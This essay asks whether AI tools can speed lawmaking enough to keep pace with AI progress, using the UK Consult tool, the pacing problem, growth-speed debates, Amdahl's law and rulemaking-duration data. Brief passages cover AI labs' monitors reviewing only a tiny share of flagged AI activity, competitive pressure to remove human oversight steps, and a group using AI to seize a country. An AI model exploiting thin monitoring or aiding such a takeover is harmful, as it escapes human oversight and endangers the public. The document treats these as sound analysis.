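# Can AI Tools Speed Up Lawmaking and Institutional Adaptation?

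## Why laws and institutions trail AI, and how AI tools might help

Artificial intelligence has improved faster than laws, agencies and schools have adapted to it. Governments now use AI themselves to search documents, sort letters from the public, summarise evidence and write first drafts. If these tools shorten the time it takes to address a problem with a rule, faster AI progress would also speed up governance, but if they only save officials some reading and typing, the gap will keep growing.

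In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which ministers had appointed to review water regulation in England and Wales, asked the public how to fix the system and received more than 50,000 responses. An AI tool called Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking its work. The UK government claimed in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* that the tool had helped speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, which regulates water companies' prices, but did not say by how much.

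The dates alone don't show whether Consult sped up the legislation. The commission closed its call for evidence on 23 April 2025 and published its final report 89 days later, on 21 July, so any time Consult saved was within those 89 days. More than sixteen months after the report, the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, complained in a press release of 2 December 2026, *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*, that ministers had still not published the bill they had promised for that year. Consult may have brought the report out weeks earlier, and that may have moved the whole timetable forward, but those weeks may equally have been lost in the wait that followed.

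### Hours and calendars

Someone who applies for a passport might spend half an hour on the form and then wait several weeks. The half-hour is working time, the time people spend on a task. Elapsed time is the whole period from the start of a process to its end, including the waiting. Software that fills in the form in five minutes saves most of the working time, but the passport still comes on the same day.

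The UK government forecasts that its Consult tool will save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, measured in working time. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), written by the Incubator for AI, the government team behind the tool, puts the number of public consultations at around 600 a year, so the average saving is 125 person-days each. A team of five would need 25 working days to do that much reading, so an average consultation could finish roughly five weeks sooner if nothing else delayed it. Savings would vary widely around this average, since some consultations draw over 100,000 responses. According to another government description of the tool, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, analysis by hand takes months.

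In the debate over AI, a lagging process is one, such as legislation or retraining, that people think will speed up less than AI capabilities do. Online shopping has a similar lag. Ordering shoes now takes seconds, but delivery has sped up less and still takes a day or more. In a uniform speedup, every process, including governance and adaptation, runs faster by the same factor. If a film of a house fire plays at double speed, the fire spreads twice as fast and the fire engine drives twice as fast, so the engine arrives at the same point in the story.

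### The pacing problem

The widening gap between the speed of technology and that of law is usually called the pacing problem, a term that *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (Brennan Center, 2024) credits to the legal scholar Gary Marchant. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert used it as the subtitle of their 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, when nanotechnology and genetics were the pressing examples. The idea is older than the term, since the sociologist William Ogburn wrote in 1922 of a "cultural lag" between material change and the customs that adjust to it.

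The pacing problem arises because technology often improves exponentially, while governing institutions by default change at a steady, linear pace. The gap therefore widens every year even if legislators work as hard as before. Some technologies end up under rules written for older ones, and others under no rules at all.

The Brennan Center essay also breaks the problem down in two ways. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, named three causes in 2018: technology changes at an accelerating rate, the public adopts it more eagerly, and political systems lose their ability to adapt. Marci Harris, who co-wrote the essay and runs a foundation that helps legislatures modernise, distinguished three ways the US Congress falls behind: it trails changes in industry and society, it trails the executive branch, and it is late in adopting modern tools for its own offices. AI tools for legislators directly address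 the last of these. It is much less clear whether better office tools then help Congress catch up with industry, and most of the disagreement is about this question.

Governments could narrow the gap by slowing the technology or by speeding up lawmaking. Ordinary legislative procedure has recently been slow. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, and will be difficult to amend.

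### From a problem to an enforced rule

Procedures differ between countries, and between laws and the regulations agencies issue under them, but the stages are roughly the same. First, somebody has to notice a problem and get others to treat it as urgent. In the water case, public anger over sewage spills, rising bills and executives' bonuses had built up for years before ministers commissioned a review in 2024.

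Officials then gather evidence by collecting data, commissioning studies and hearing from the people affected. The Independent Water Commission (2025) put 73 questions to the public and gave them eight weeks to respond. A tool that sorts responses faster does not shorten those eight weeks, because respondents need the time to write.

Drafting turns an intention into text that courts can apply. Governments often publish a plain-language plan first, called a white paper in Britain, and specialist lawyers then write the clauses. Consulting means showing a proposal to the public and considering the replies. In US rulemaking, executive agencies usually have to allow a period for public comment before they issue binding regulations. A single reform may go through consultation more than once. The outcome page of the Independent Water Commission's *Independent Commission for Water* call for evidence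 says that the UK and Welsh governments would respond to the final report and then consult on their own proposals, including potential legislation.

Negotiation continues throughout this process and often after it. Ministers, parties, companies and local leaders bargain over what the law should contain, and its contents can change late. On 29 September 2026, fourteen months after the commission reported, the Prime Minister announced that the Water Bill would also lift the limits on how many shares the government may own in water companies. Ministers still had to develop new powers for local leaders, according to *Pathway to stronger public control of the water industry revealed*, a release from the environment department, Defra. Faster reading would not have produced the decision on share ownership earlier, because it depended on what the government wanted.

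Voting follows, usually after committees have gone through the text and members have proposed amendments. Once a law has passed, someone still has to put it into force by setting start dates, writing detailed rules under it and staffing any new body. In January 2026, The Independent's *Water companies to undergo 'MOTs'* reported that Ofwat would probably survive until at least 2027 and that nobody could yet say when its successor would start work. The House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026) asked for the new regulatory framework by 2030. Enforcement comes last and continues indefinitely, through inspections, checks on the data that companies supply, and penalties.

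Some of the delay is useful. In *The 30-Day problem*, a student essay from Oxford's school of government, Enow argues that slow democratic procedure often reveals risks that rushed action misses, and gives the EU's long deliberations over the AI Act as an example. One essay cannot show how often that happens, but it is a reason not to assume that all the time between proposal and law is wasted.

### What the tools can do, and at which stage

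Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, treat policymaking as the processing of information, on the ground that officials have too much of it and too little attention. They divide the work into four functions and describe what a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, can do in each:

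- Collection is finding relevant material. A model can search more parliamentary debates, existing policies and citizens' comments than a team could read.
- Interpretation is working out what the material means. A model can compare and analyse large sets of documents in a form that people can review.
- Synthesis is bringing it together. A model can point to patterns across documents and write a first overall view for experts to attack, or go through a human interpretation in search of bias.
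- Drafting is writing the policy and the papers around it. Fourie and colleagues think that models are "perhaps the most capable" here, producing fluent first drafts and rewording the same content for different readers.

Legislatures and agencies had or were building most of these kinds of tools before language models became common in offices. Except for Consult, the examples below come from the Brennan Center's early 2024 survey.

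| What the tool does | Example | Function | Stage it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions from an archive of official reports | Project Galileo, at the US Congress's audit office | Collection | Gathering evidence |
| Transcribes committee hearings and sittings | Estonia's parliament | Collection | Gathering evidence, voting |
| Sorts public comments | Consult in the UK, Ulysses in Brazil | Interpretation | Consulting |
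| Groups similar amendments together | Italy's parliament | Interpretation | Negotiating, voting |
| Displays how a bill would change existing law | Comparative Print Suite, US House of Representatives | Interpretation | Drafting, voting |
| Summarises and classifies citizens' suggestions | Better Reykjavik, in Iceland | Synthesis | Noticing a problem |
| Maps where public opinion agrees and divides | vTaiwan | Synthesis | Consulting |
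| Writes first drafts of public documents | General chatbots in legislative offices | Drafting | Drafting |

The table has many entries for the early stages and few for the late ones, with no row for putting a law into force. Tools help people prepare for a negotiation or a vote, for instance by grouping amendments, but they do not do the bargaining or shorten the parliamentary calendar. Fourie and colleagues' scheme also leans toward the early stages. If policymaking is only information processing, language models can help at every stage, but if it is also a contest over who gets what, much of the process lies outside all four functions.

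Lobbyists have AI tools too. The Brennan Center essay opens with an advertisement for software that lets them find, in seconds, the passages relevant to each client in a defence bill of more than 2,500 pages.

Checking also takes time. Language models produce confident text that may be wrong, including invented sources and figures, so Fourie and colleagues want officials to treat every output as unverified until someone has compared it with the original sources. They want a named person to answer for each decision a model contributes to. They also warn that officials who rely on the tools for years may lose the skill to do the work or check it themselves. In the water case, two hours of machine work required 22 hours of expert attention, which is still far less than reading everything by hand would have taken.

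### Adaptation outside the law

A country can pass a sensible law about AI and still cope badly with the technology. Workers whose jobs change have to learn new skills, and schools have to decide what to teach and how to examine it when chatbots can do much of pupils' homework. AI tools may help by tutoring learners individually or doing some of teachers' preparation and marking. Here too, software leaves some limits in place, such as the length of a school year and the speed at which people absorb new material.

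Institutions also have to make decisions that statutes leave to them, such as whether a hospital should buy a diagnostic system or which complaints a regulator should pursue. Developers offer tools for this work that forecast outcomes, summarise the views of a divided group, or propose wording that most of its members could accept. These tools can be useful even if they save no time, because they may lead to better decisions.

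### Two answers and a yardstick

The optimistic view is that much of the delay in governing comes from reading, sorting and writing, which AI tools already do quickly and will do better as they improve. If so, faster AI progress would also speed up lawmaking, teaching and institutional decisions.

On the skeptical view, legal waiting periods, bargaining, elections and the speed at which people learn determine how long lawmaking and institutional change take, and AI tools do little to change these. If so, faster AI progress would widen the gap between AI and institutions, no matter how many hours the tools save officials.

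Either answer depends on how fast AI is advancing. The best-known measure comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates are close to four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time, and *When AI builds itself* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, gives "roughly every four months".

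Four months is a reasonable working figure, but with wide margins. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest model it tested that spring had already reached that limit. The tasks are also mostly software work, so the trend doesn't directly measure how well a model drafts a statute.

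The uncertainty in the doubling time matters a great deal over the length of a legislative process. If task length kept doubling every four months for three years, about the time the EU needed for its AI Act, it would grow 512-fold between the first proposal and the final vote. At METR's 89-day pace the factor would be about 5,000, and at the 196-day pace about 48. Nobody has observed a four-month trend for that long, so these figures illustrate scale and are not forecasts. By the same arithmetic, cutting five weeks from the three years, the average saving calculated above for a consultation, would lower the factor from 512 to a little over 400. Halving the three years would lower it to about 23.

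## The argument over a uniform speedup

AI tools that help officials write rules also help programmers write software, including the software behind the next AI system. If AI then improves twice as fast, a law that takes two years instead of three will be further behind the technology it governs, because AI will have made four years of progress at the old rate. Whether AI helps governance keep up therefore depends on how much it speeds up both lawmaking and AI development, and studies of how much time a tool saves officials measure only the first.

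If AI speeds up everything uniformly, including lawmaking, slowing AI down doesn't help governance, because lawmaking slows with it. But if lawmaking lags behind, society loses some control as AI speeds up, and governments have reason to slow AI down or to shorten the slowest stages of their own lawmaking. The argument grew out of a dispute, around 2013, over whether faster economic growth makes the far future better or worse.

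### Why hastening everything might change little

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that the overall speed of progress matters little. He is responding to the common argument that science and growth have improved life for centuries, so more of both, sooner, must be valuable. He accepts the history but doubts that it is much evidence about the long run. Better technology improves life when it arrives and helps people invent the next technology, which is why progress and welfare have risen together. But growth has physical limits, and reaching them a century early makes no lasting difference. If the world of 1800 had turned overnight into the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been far more pleasant, and then the same history would have followed a hundred years earlier.

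Christiano argues that faster progress improves our ability to cope with dangers but also brings them on at almost the same rate. This is because almost all the dangers that could permanently harm humanity come from human activity, mostly from technology that people have yet to invent. How quickly people create problems compared with how quickly they solve them matters more than the overall pace. He considered relative rates of intellectual progress about ten times as important as the overall rate.

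Natural disasters are an exception, because the timing of asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions doesn't depend on technological progress. One reader objected that even a 0.01% yearly risk of a decisive event adds up to about 10% over a thousand years. Christiano thought the true risk was lower. In any case, bringing all progress forward by one year removes only one year's exposure, or at most 0.01%.

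Christiano was more positive about growth in an online exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that speeding up everything would be neutral, so what matters is which things growth does not speed up. He argued that growth speeds up most of what people deliberately try to do, including education, the sciences, and collective decision-making and governance. It does not speed up ageing, disease or natural disasters. It speeds up only some of the causes of wars and accidents, so a faster-growing world would go through fewer wars before reaching any given technology. He concluded that growth helps as long as people are mostly trying to do good things.

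Christiano's list includes governance because people deliberately work on it. But lawmaking also resembles his in-between cases, since research and drafting can speed up while elections stay on the same schedule. He was also writing about economic growth, which gives nearly every ministry and school somewhat more resources. AI progress is less even and may transform AI laboratories long before it affects parliamentary committees. His reasoning shows that a uniform speedup would be roughly neutral, but not that AI will cause one.

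### Less time to think

Yudkowsky's argument rests on a distinction between serial and parallel work. Ten people can search ten archives in parallel, but a proof must be written before anyone can check it, so those two steps are serial. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013), he expected research on "Friendly AI", his name for AI with goals that are good for humanity, to be mostly serial because each insight would depend on earlier ones. He thought builders of unsafe AI could work in parallel, combining many separately developed parts and using computing power to make up for poor understanding.

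Faster economic growth provides more researchers and computers but leaves fewer years before the deadline, so it favours the builders of unsafe AI. Yudkowsky wrote that "higher economic growth speeds up time", and that he would rather have a deadline of 2055 than 2035.

Christiano answered that better education and public debate would help people make wise choices about AI, such as delaying an unsafe system. Yudkowsky asked how faster growth would lead to such a choice. He thought civilisation would face the decision at a particular level of scientific development, and that faster growth would only give people less time to think before they got there. He added that a poorer world would not necessarily be wiser. He was comparing the actual world with one that had reached the 2013 level of development in 2003.

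They also disagreed about how to judge such a scenario. Christiano listed many claims that all had to be true for Yudkowsky's argument to work, gave none of them more than an even chance, and put their combined probability below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make a moon landing look impossible by listing enough supposedly necessary steps and leaving out the alternative routes. Christiano was unconvinced that extra workers harm understanding, and said that engineers don't usually understand a dam less because more people are working on it.

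Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, thought that Yudkowsky had the effect of growth backwards. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, she pointed out that growth with a constant population means each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done in parallel, and a self-driving car gives back the hours the researcher used to spend in traffic. Grace likened this to slowing time down. She allowed for an exception if growth sped up everything but important activities such as thinking and preparing, though she doubted that it did.

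Grace's exception matters a great deal for lawmaking. As she would predict, a tool that sorts 50,000 consultation responses gives officials more time to think before a deadline, unless managers fill that time with other work. But governments can learn some things only by waiting. To find out whether its first rule on chatbots works, a legislature has to pass the rule and watch how companies respond, and extra analysts can't make the companies respond sooner. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post noted that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that looks serial. Regions that try different rules at the same time do something similar, and that could help governments more than faster reading.

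### Moving the whole curve a year earlier

The philosopher Toby Ord gives a simple model of the question in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He draws the quality of human life as a curve that rises over time and ends when humanity does, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. If a burst of progress moves science, the economy, institutions and moral norms all forward by one year, the whole curve shifts one year to the left.

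What this does to the total depends on what sets the end date. Write q(first) for the value of the year that humanity skips at the start and q(extra) for the value of an additional year at the end:

- If the end date is fixed, the change in the total is q(extra) − q(first).
- If the end comes at a certain stage of progress, it moves a year earlier too, and the change is −q(first).

Suppose the current year is worth 10 units and a year at the far end is worth 100. Advancing progress by a year gains 90 units if the end date is fixed, but loses 10 if the end date depends on progress. Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

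The sun would burn out or an asteroid would strike at a fixed time, but the timing of nuclear war, resource exhaustion or a slow build-up of bureaucracy would depend on progress. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is likelier, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He objects that people who praise progress rarely ask which kind to expect, although the answer can determine whether speeding up progress is a gain or a loss.

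Ord's model describes a single jump forward, whereas a uniform speedup changes the pace for good. If the end of history depends on progress, a uniform speedup loses much more than a single jump. If all of history ran at double speed until its end, people would pass through the same levels of wellbeing in half the time, and the total would be half as large. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept that, since those people would get better lives sooner. Ord considers this defence troubling because it lets people today take from future people.

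The assumption that everything advances together matters most for governance. Ord notes that if only some areas advanced, the others might hold them back. He calls advancing some kinds of progress relative to others "differential progress" and treats it as a different intervention from advancing all progress. If advancing everything is harmful but advancing some parts is good, then advancing only the remaining parts is probably worse still. Ord thinks this might justify boosting moral or institutional progress, and perhaps delaying technology.

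Nick Beckstead had already drawn a similar distinction in 2013, between speeding up development and changing its trajectory, according to *Speeding up development*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some people argue that speed matters in itself because every delay wastes an astronomical amount of potential value. Others reply that where humanity ends up matters more than how fast it gets there.

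Under Ord's definition, a drafting tool for legislators produces differential progress only if it speeds up lawmaking more than the same technology speeds up AI.

### The bottleneck formula

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program can run when only part of it can use additional processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, applies the same reasoning to people who delegate tasks to AI agents. For a process such as making a rule, the formula is:

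speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the compressible share, the fraction of the elapsed time that AI tools could shorten, and k is how many times faster the tools make that part. If the process took 1 unit of time before, the fixed stages still take 1 − f and the rest shrinks from f to f/k. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time. As k grows, f/k approaches zero, but the fixed stages remain, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

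Suppose a rule takes 36 months to make. Analysis and drafting, the compressible third, take 12 months, and the other 24 go to fixed stages such as waiting periods and votes. A tool that makes analysis and drafting four times faster cuts those 12 months to 3 and the total to 27, a speedup of 36/27, or about 1.33. An infinitely fast tool would cut the total to 24 months, a speedup of 1.5.

Suppose AI capability doubles every four months, close to recent estimates, and faster AI research then cuts the doubling time to two months.

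| Case | Length of the rule | AI doubling time | Doublings before the rule is finished | Growth in AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI tools, AI at its old pace | 36 months | 4 months | 9 | 512-fold |
| Fourfold tools, AI at its old pace | 27 months | 4 months | 6.75 | about 110-fold |
| Fourfold tools, AI twice as fast | 27 months | 2 months | 13.5 | about 11,600-fold |
| Infinitely fast tools, AI twice as fast | 24 months | 2 months | 12 | about 4,100-fold |
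| Uniform speedup by a factor of two | 18 months | 2 months | 9 | 512-fold |

In the second row, the tools give lawmakers an advantage. In the third, lawmakers have the same tools and finish just as quickly, but AI advances by 13.5 doublings before the rule is ready, compared with 9 when they had no tools. Only the last row shows a uniform speedup, which is impossible for this rule because its fixed stages alone take more than 18 months.

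By the formula, if AI progress becomes A times faster, the compressible share must be at least 1 − 1/A for the process to keep up, even with infinitely fast tools. That is half of the process for a doubling of speed and nine tenths for a tenfold speedup. If tools make the compressible part only four times faster, that part must be at least two thirds of the process to match a doubling.

A doubling of the pace is hypothetical but plausible. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a METR report on Anthropic's use of its own AI systems in research. METR thought these systems were probably helping the company improve its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. That estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and it doesn't imply that the general doubling time has fallen to two months.

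AI companies have bottlenecks too. An AI research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, and Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. The more of the work a company automates, the more speed it gains by removing the remaining human steps. If AI instantly does 90% of a process, the whole process can run at most 10 times as fast, and at 95% the limit is 20 times. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate those last steps too, which they consider dangerous.

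Companies can remove many of these steps without outside approval. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and staff read about 50 of them. A ministry that read so small a share of public comments would have a legal problem. Even if the same share of the work in AI research and lawmaking could be sped up at first, that share would probably grow faster in AI research, because the people who run the process are also allowed to redesign it.

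### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that stages happen one after another, that the fixed stages stay fixed, and that the tools change nothing else. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, uses the same formula and then lists ways real work differs from it. Elapsed time depends on the critical path, the chain of stages that sets the finishing date. Engineers who check a design while others are still writing it can finish earlier without doing less work. A faster design tool may save no time if its output already had to wait for a mandatory review.

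Suppose officials working on the hypothetical rule can do six of the 12 months of analysis during a consultation that would last six months anyway. The process then takes 30 months without AI tools. Making analysis and drafting four times faster now shortens only the other six months, which brings the total to 25.5 months, a speedup of less than 1.2. By contrast, running two fixed six-month stages at the same time would save a government six months without any AI.

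A better draft might also shorten negotiation. If bargaining takes ten of the 24 fixed months, and a draft that anticipates the main objections saves four of them, then together with the faster analysis the rule takes 23 months. That is a speedup of 1.57, above the supposed ceiling of 1.5. The formula still holds, but the compressible share was larger than it seemed because negotiation was never really a fixed stage. A tool that helps parties find an acceptable compromise could therefore matter more than one that writes clauses faster.

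More drafts can also slow everyone down. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that when work reaches reviewers faster than they can check it, the queue grows. A committee that can examine ten proposals a month keeps up with eight, but if AI tools double the number to 16, the backlog grows by six every month. The paper recommends quick early filters to decide what gets a thorough check, as long as they don't replace the final check. A legislature could do the same, although filtering proposals from citizens or members is a political decision, unlike filtering chip designs.

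Late changes force people to repeat earlier work. In the chip-design paper's example, which it presents as invented, drafting takes 20 units of time, coordination 10 and checking 70. Making drafting 20 times faster cuts the total only from 100 to 81. If engineers can also keep three quarters of their earlier checks after a change, which adds 4 units of record-keeping, the total falls to 32.5. An amendment to a bill can similarly invalidate earlier legal and cost analysis, so a tool that shows which analysis still holds might save more time than a drafting tool.

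Governments can also redesign procedures. A legislature could shorten a waiting period, or pass a broad law once and let an agency update the details. With delegation, later updates do not have to wait for the legislature. But the agency's rulemaking still takes time, and delegation also gives more power to officials whom voters cannot remove directly.

Finally, the formula concerns a single task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* compares Amdahl's law with John Gustafson's 1988 observation that people with more processors often solve more problems in the same time instead of solving one problem faster. An agency might use AI to prepare ten rules at once, each still taking 27 months. That would help with a backlog but do little for the newest problem on the list. In the paper's model, AI agents cannot speed up the novel part of a task, which people have to think through themselves. If that is right,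 AI will speed up rules on unfamiliar technology less than routine updates, and AI regulation would be among the harder rules to speed up.

### Bringing helpful tools forward

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people can deliberately speed up particular AI applications, such as forecasting systems, tools for negotiating and checking agreements, and automated research on AI safety. Governments therefore need not wait for general AI progress to deliver useful tools. Existential security means safety from catastrophes that could end humanity or ruin its future.

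They accept that markets will eventually build most valuable applications, so nobody should expect to speed one up by decades. The gain might be a few weeks or months for commercially obvious products, and could be many months or even years for tools that few companies have a reason to build. Small gains could matter because they can change the order in which capabilities arrive. If an AI system that helps people make dangerous weapons comes out in June, a monitoring system that catches them is worth far more in May than in July. A given head start is worth more when AI improves faster. Six months is one and a half doublings at the four-month pace and three at the two-month pace.

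Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to bring a tool forward:

- Collect specialised training data and build tests of performance, which give developers a target.
- Build software around an existing model that makes it better at a particular task.
- Persuade companies and governments to spend computing power on the application.
- Remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as awkward interfaces, weak privacy protection or a lack of trust.

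One advantage of this approach is that a single group can start on its own, whereas delaying a harmful technology often requires wide agreement. The paper also acknowledges that tools that help groups coordinate could help a clique take power, and that tools that make commitments binding could lock in bad choices.

Their argument about ordering concerns capabilities, but a capability affects governance only once an institution uses it. In the hypothetical 36-month rule, getting a drafting tool six months earlier doesn't help if officials have already finished the draft or aren't allowed to use the tool. The fourth method on the list might therefore matter most to governments. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's emphasis on negotiation is promising for a related reason, since drafting tools don't speed up bargaining. Experiments are needed to test whether negotiation tools do.

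### Problems that arrive before the help

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against the view that most preparation can wait because much more capable AI will eventually solve the problems for us. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" accepts that a uniform speedup would leave the course of history unchanged. But it argues that human thought and institutional schedules are hard to accelerate, so speeding up technology is like slowing down people. It imagines the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 happening to a population that is awake for one hour and forty minutes a day. In another version, the whole century takes ten years, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days.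 Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think every problem needs early work. Searching by hand for new medicines makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better. They recommend preparing for problems that will arrive before AI is capable enough to help. For instance, a group could use intermediate AI systems to seize control of a country, and would then also control any better systems that came later. Some opportunities also close early. Rival states might agree now to share the benefits of advanced AI, while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

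Other problems have long lead times. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that even superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would necessarily shorten this much. Leaders often hold office for years, so whoever is in power when the change begins may stay in power throughout. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to loosen rules that keep officials from using advanced AI, train staff and build trust before the tools become essential. They also suggest slowing the most rapid phase of progress. One way to do this is to start that phase earlier, which would spread the change over more years.

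The case for urgency would be weaker if a century of progress took fifty years instead of ten, because governments would have time to revise most rules several times. The claim about treaties is also a judgement, not a measurement. Even so, the order of steps matters, because a law that lets an agency update AI rules quickly must first pass through the slow procedure. If the hypothetical legislature starts while AI capability still doubles every four months, and that pace holds, AI goes through fewer than seven doublings before the new procedure exists. If it waits until the doubling time has fallen to two months, AI goes through 13.5 doublings.

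## Where the time goes when laws and rules are made

The 36-month rule in the bottleneck calculations was hypothetical, and real durations vary widely. Canada's Parliament passed one pandemic bill in a day, while the US workplace safety agency took more than 19 years to finish a rule on silica dust. Official statistics show how long laws and rules usually take, and the dates of a single law show which stages took the time. But no record separates drafting from bargaining, so any figure for the share of time that could be cut is an estimate.

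### Laws in Europe and Canada

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must then approve the same text. Negotiators usually settle the differences in private meetings called trilogues. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers the 415 laws the EU completed this way between July 2019 and July 2024. It measures the time from the Commission's proposal to the signing of the law.

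| Laws | Number | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 415 | 20 months |
| All except those under the urgent procedure | 354 | 24 months |
| Agreed at first reading | 355 | 17 months |
| Agreed at early second reading | 60 | 39 months |
| Under the urgent procedure | 61 | 1.7 months |

In a first-reading agreement, Parliament and the Council settle the text before Parliament adopts a formal position. They agreed on the 60 slower laws only after Parliament had adopted its position. Nearly all of these laws belonged to the EU's seven-year budget package, which the Commission proposed in 2018, and the 2019 election interrupted the negotiations.

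Ordinary lawmaking seems to have slowed a little. In the previous term, first-reading agreements took 18 months on average, according to a chart by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), and Parliament hardly used its urgent procedure. In the later term, the average was 17 months, or 20 without the urgent laws.

Parliament published average times without medians, but individual cases show how widely they vary. A decision to add capital to the European Investment Fund took 37 days. A directive on women on company boards was stuck in the Council for ten years. The Commission proposed new rules on coordinating social security in 2016, and negotiators reached provisional deals in 2019 and 2021, but the member states rejected both and the proposal was still pending in 2024. Faster drafting would have done little to speed up the last two, because governments already had a text and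 disagreed about it.

National parliaments can be quicker, especially when the government controls the main chamber. Feldman and Brandstater (2023) found that the average Canadian government bill took over 250 days from introduction to royal assent just before the pandemic, the longest in decades. In Britain, a bill on arbitration took seven months from July 2024, and one creating an Armed Forces Commissioner took ten, according to the dates in Parallel Parliament's *Government Bills currently before Parliament*.

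Writing a bill can take less time than passing one. Kim Leadbeater, the British MP who introduced a bill on assisted dying in 2024, had 85 days to work out the policy and instruct a drafter before the first debate, according to PoliticsHome, a political news site. Critics called this rushed. The Hansard Society, which studies the UK Parliament, argues that bills are likely to take longer, at least in the House of Lords, when ministers spend too little time preparing them. An AI tool might therefore shorten debate if it improved preparation, but could lengthen it if it only encouraged ministers to introduce bills sooner.

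### Agency rules in the United States

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, examined 16 rules in detail and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In a letter about these findings, Towns (2009), a member of Congress, gave averages of about one year for the Securities and Exchange Commission, five and a half for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and seven for the Food and Drug Administration.

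Two advocacy organisations have used larger samples and drawn different conclusions. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from the watchdog group Public Citizen, analysed more than 20 years of federal agendas and found that economically significant rules, those that affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, took an average of 2.4 years, and 3.8 years in 2016. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, found a median of 13 months across a broader set of rules and argued that long delays are a problem of particular agencies. A few rules that agencies completed almost instantly pulled that median down.

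| Source | Sample | Typical time | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16 case studies | Mean of about 4 years | About 1 to nearly 14 years |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules over more than 20 years | Mean of 2.4 years | Yearly averages up to 3.8 years |
| Cato Institute | A broader set of federal rules | Median of 13 months | Just over a year at the Medicare agency, about a decade at the workplace safety agency |

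Differences in sample and starting point explain much of the disagreement. Public Citizen counts from when an agency first lists a rule on its agenda, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), so its figures include much of the preparation. The two sources agree about the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the workplace safety agency. Its economically significant rules, including the silica rule, took 12 years on average in Public Citizen's data, as Safety+Health's *Public Citizen* reported. The Cato Institute says the agency moves very deliberately because it expects strong resistance from industry.

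The Federal Aviation Administration's 1998 reforms, which were meant to speed up its rulemaking, offer a rough test of whether better internal procedures save time. GAO looked at 76 significant rules from fiscal years 1995 to 2000. They generally took about two and a half years, although six took ten years or more. In the three years after the reforms, the median times for both proposing and finishing a rule went up, even though the agency published fewer rules, according to AIN's *GAO* (2007), a report in the aviation press. The later rules may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that the reforms failed.

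Some delays begin outside the agency. GAO's *Bureau of Land Management and Forest Service* lists pending legislation and a congressional moratorium on timber export rules among the reasons that land-use rules took years. White House review of a draft rule typically takes 60 days and can take 120 or more, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*, and agencies do extra work beforehand to head off objections. But officials told GAO that agencies also spent significant resources on long-standing duties to analyse paperwork burdens and effects on small businesses. AI tools could plausibly help with that analysis.

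### Waiting periods in the rules themselves

Lawmakers have also written waiting periods into the procedure. Most of these give people outside the institution time to read a proposal, object to it or prepare for it, but officials and legislators can waive or shorten nearly all of them.

| Waiting period | Length | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| US: public comment on a proposed rule | No general minimum in statute; an executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases | An agency can skip it for "good cause" or where another statute allows |
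| US: White House review of a significant rule | Up to 90 days, with possible extensions | Reviewers can finish early |
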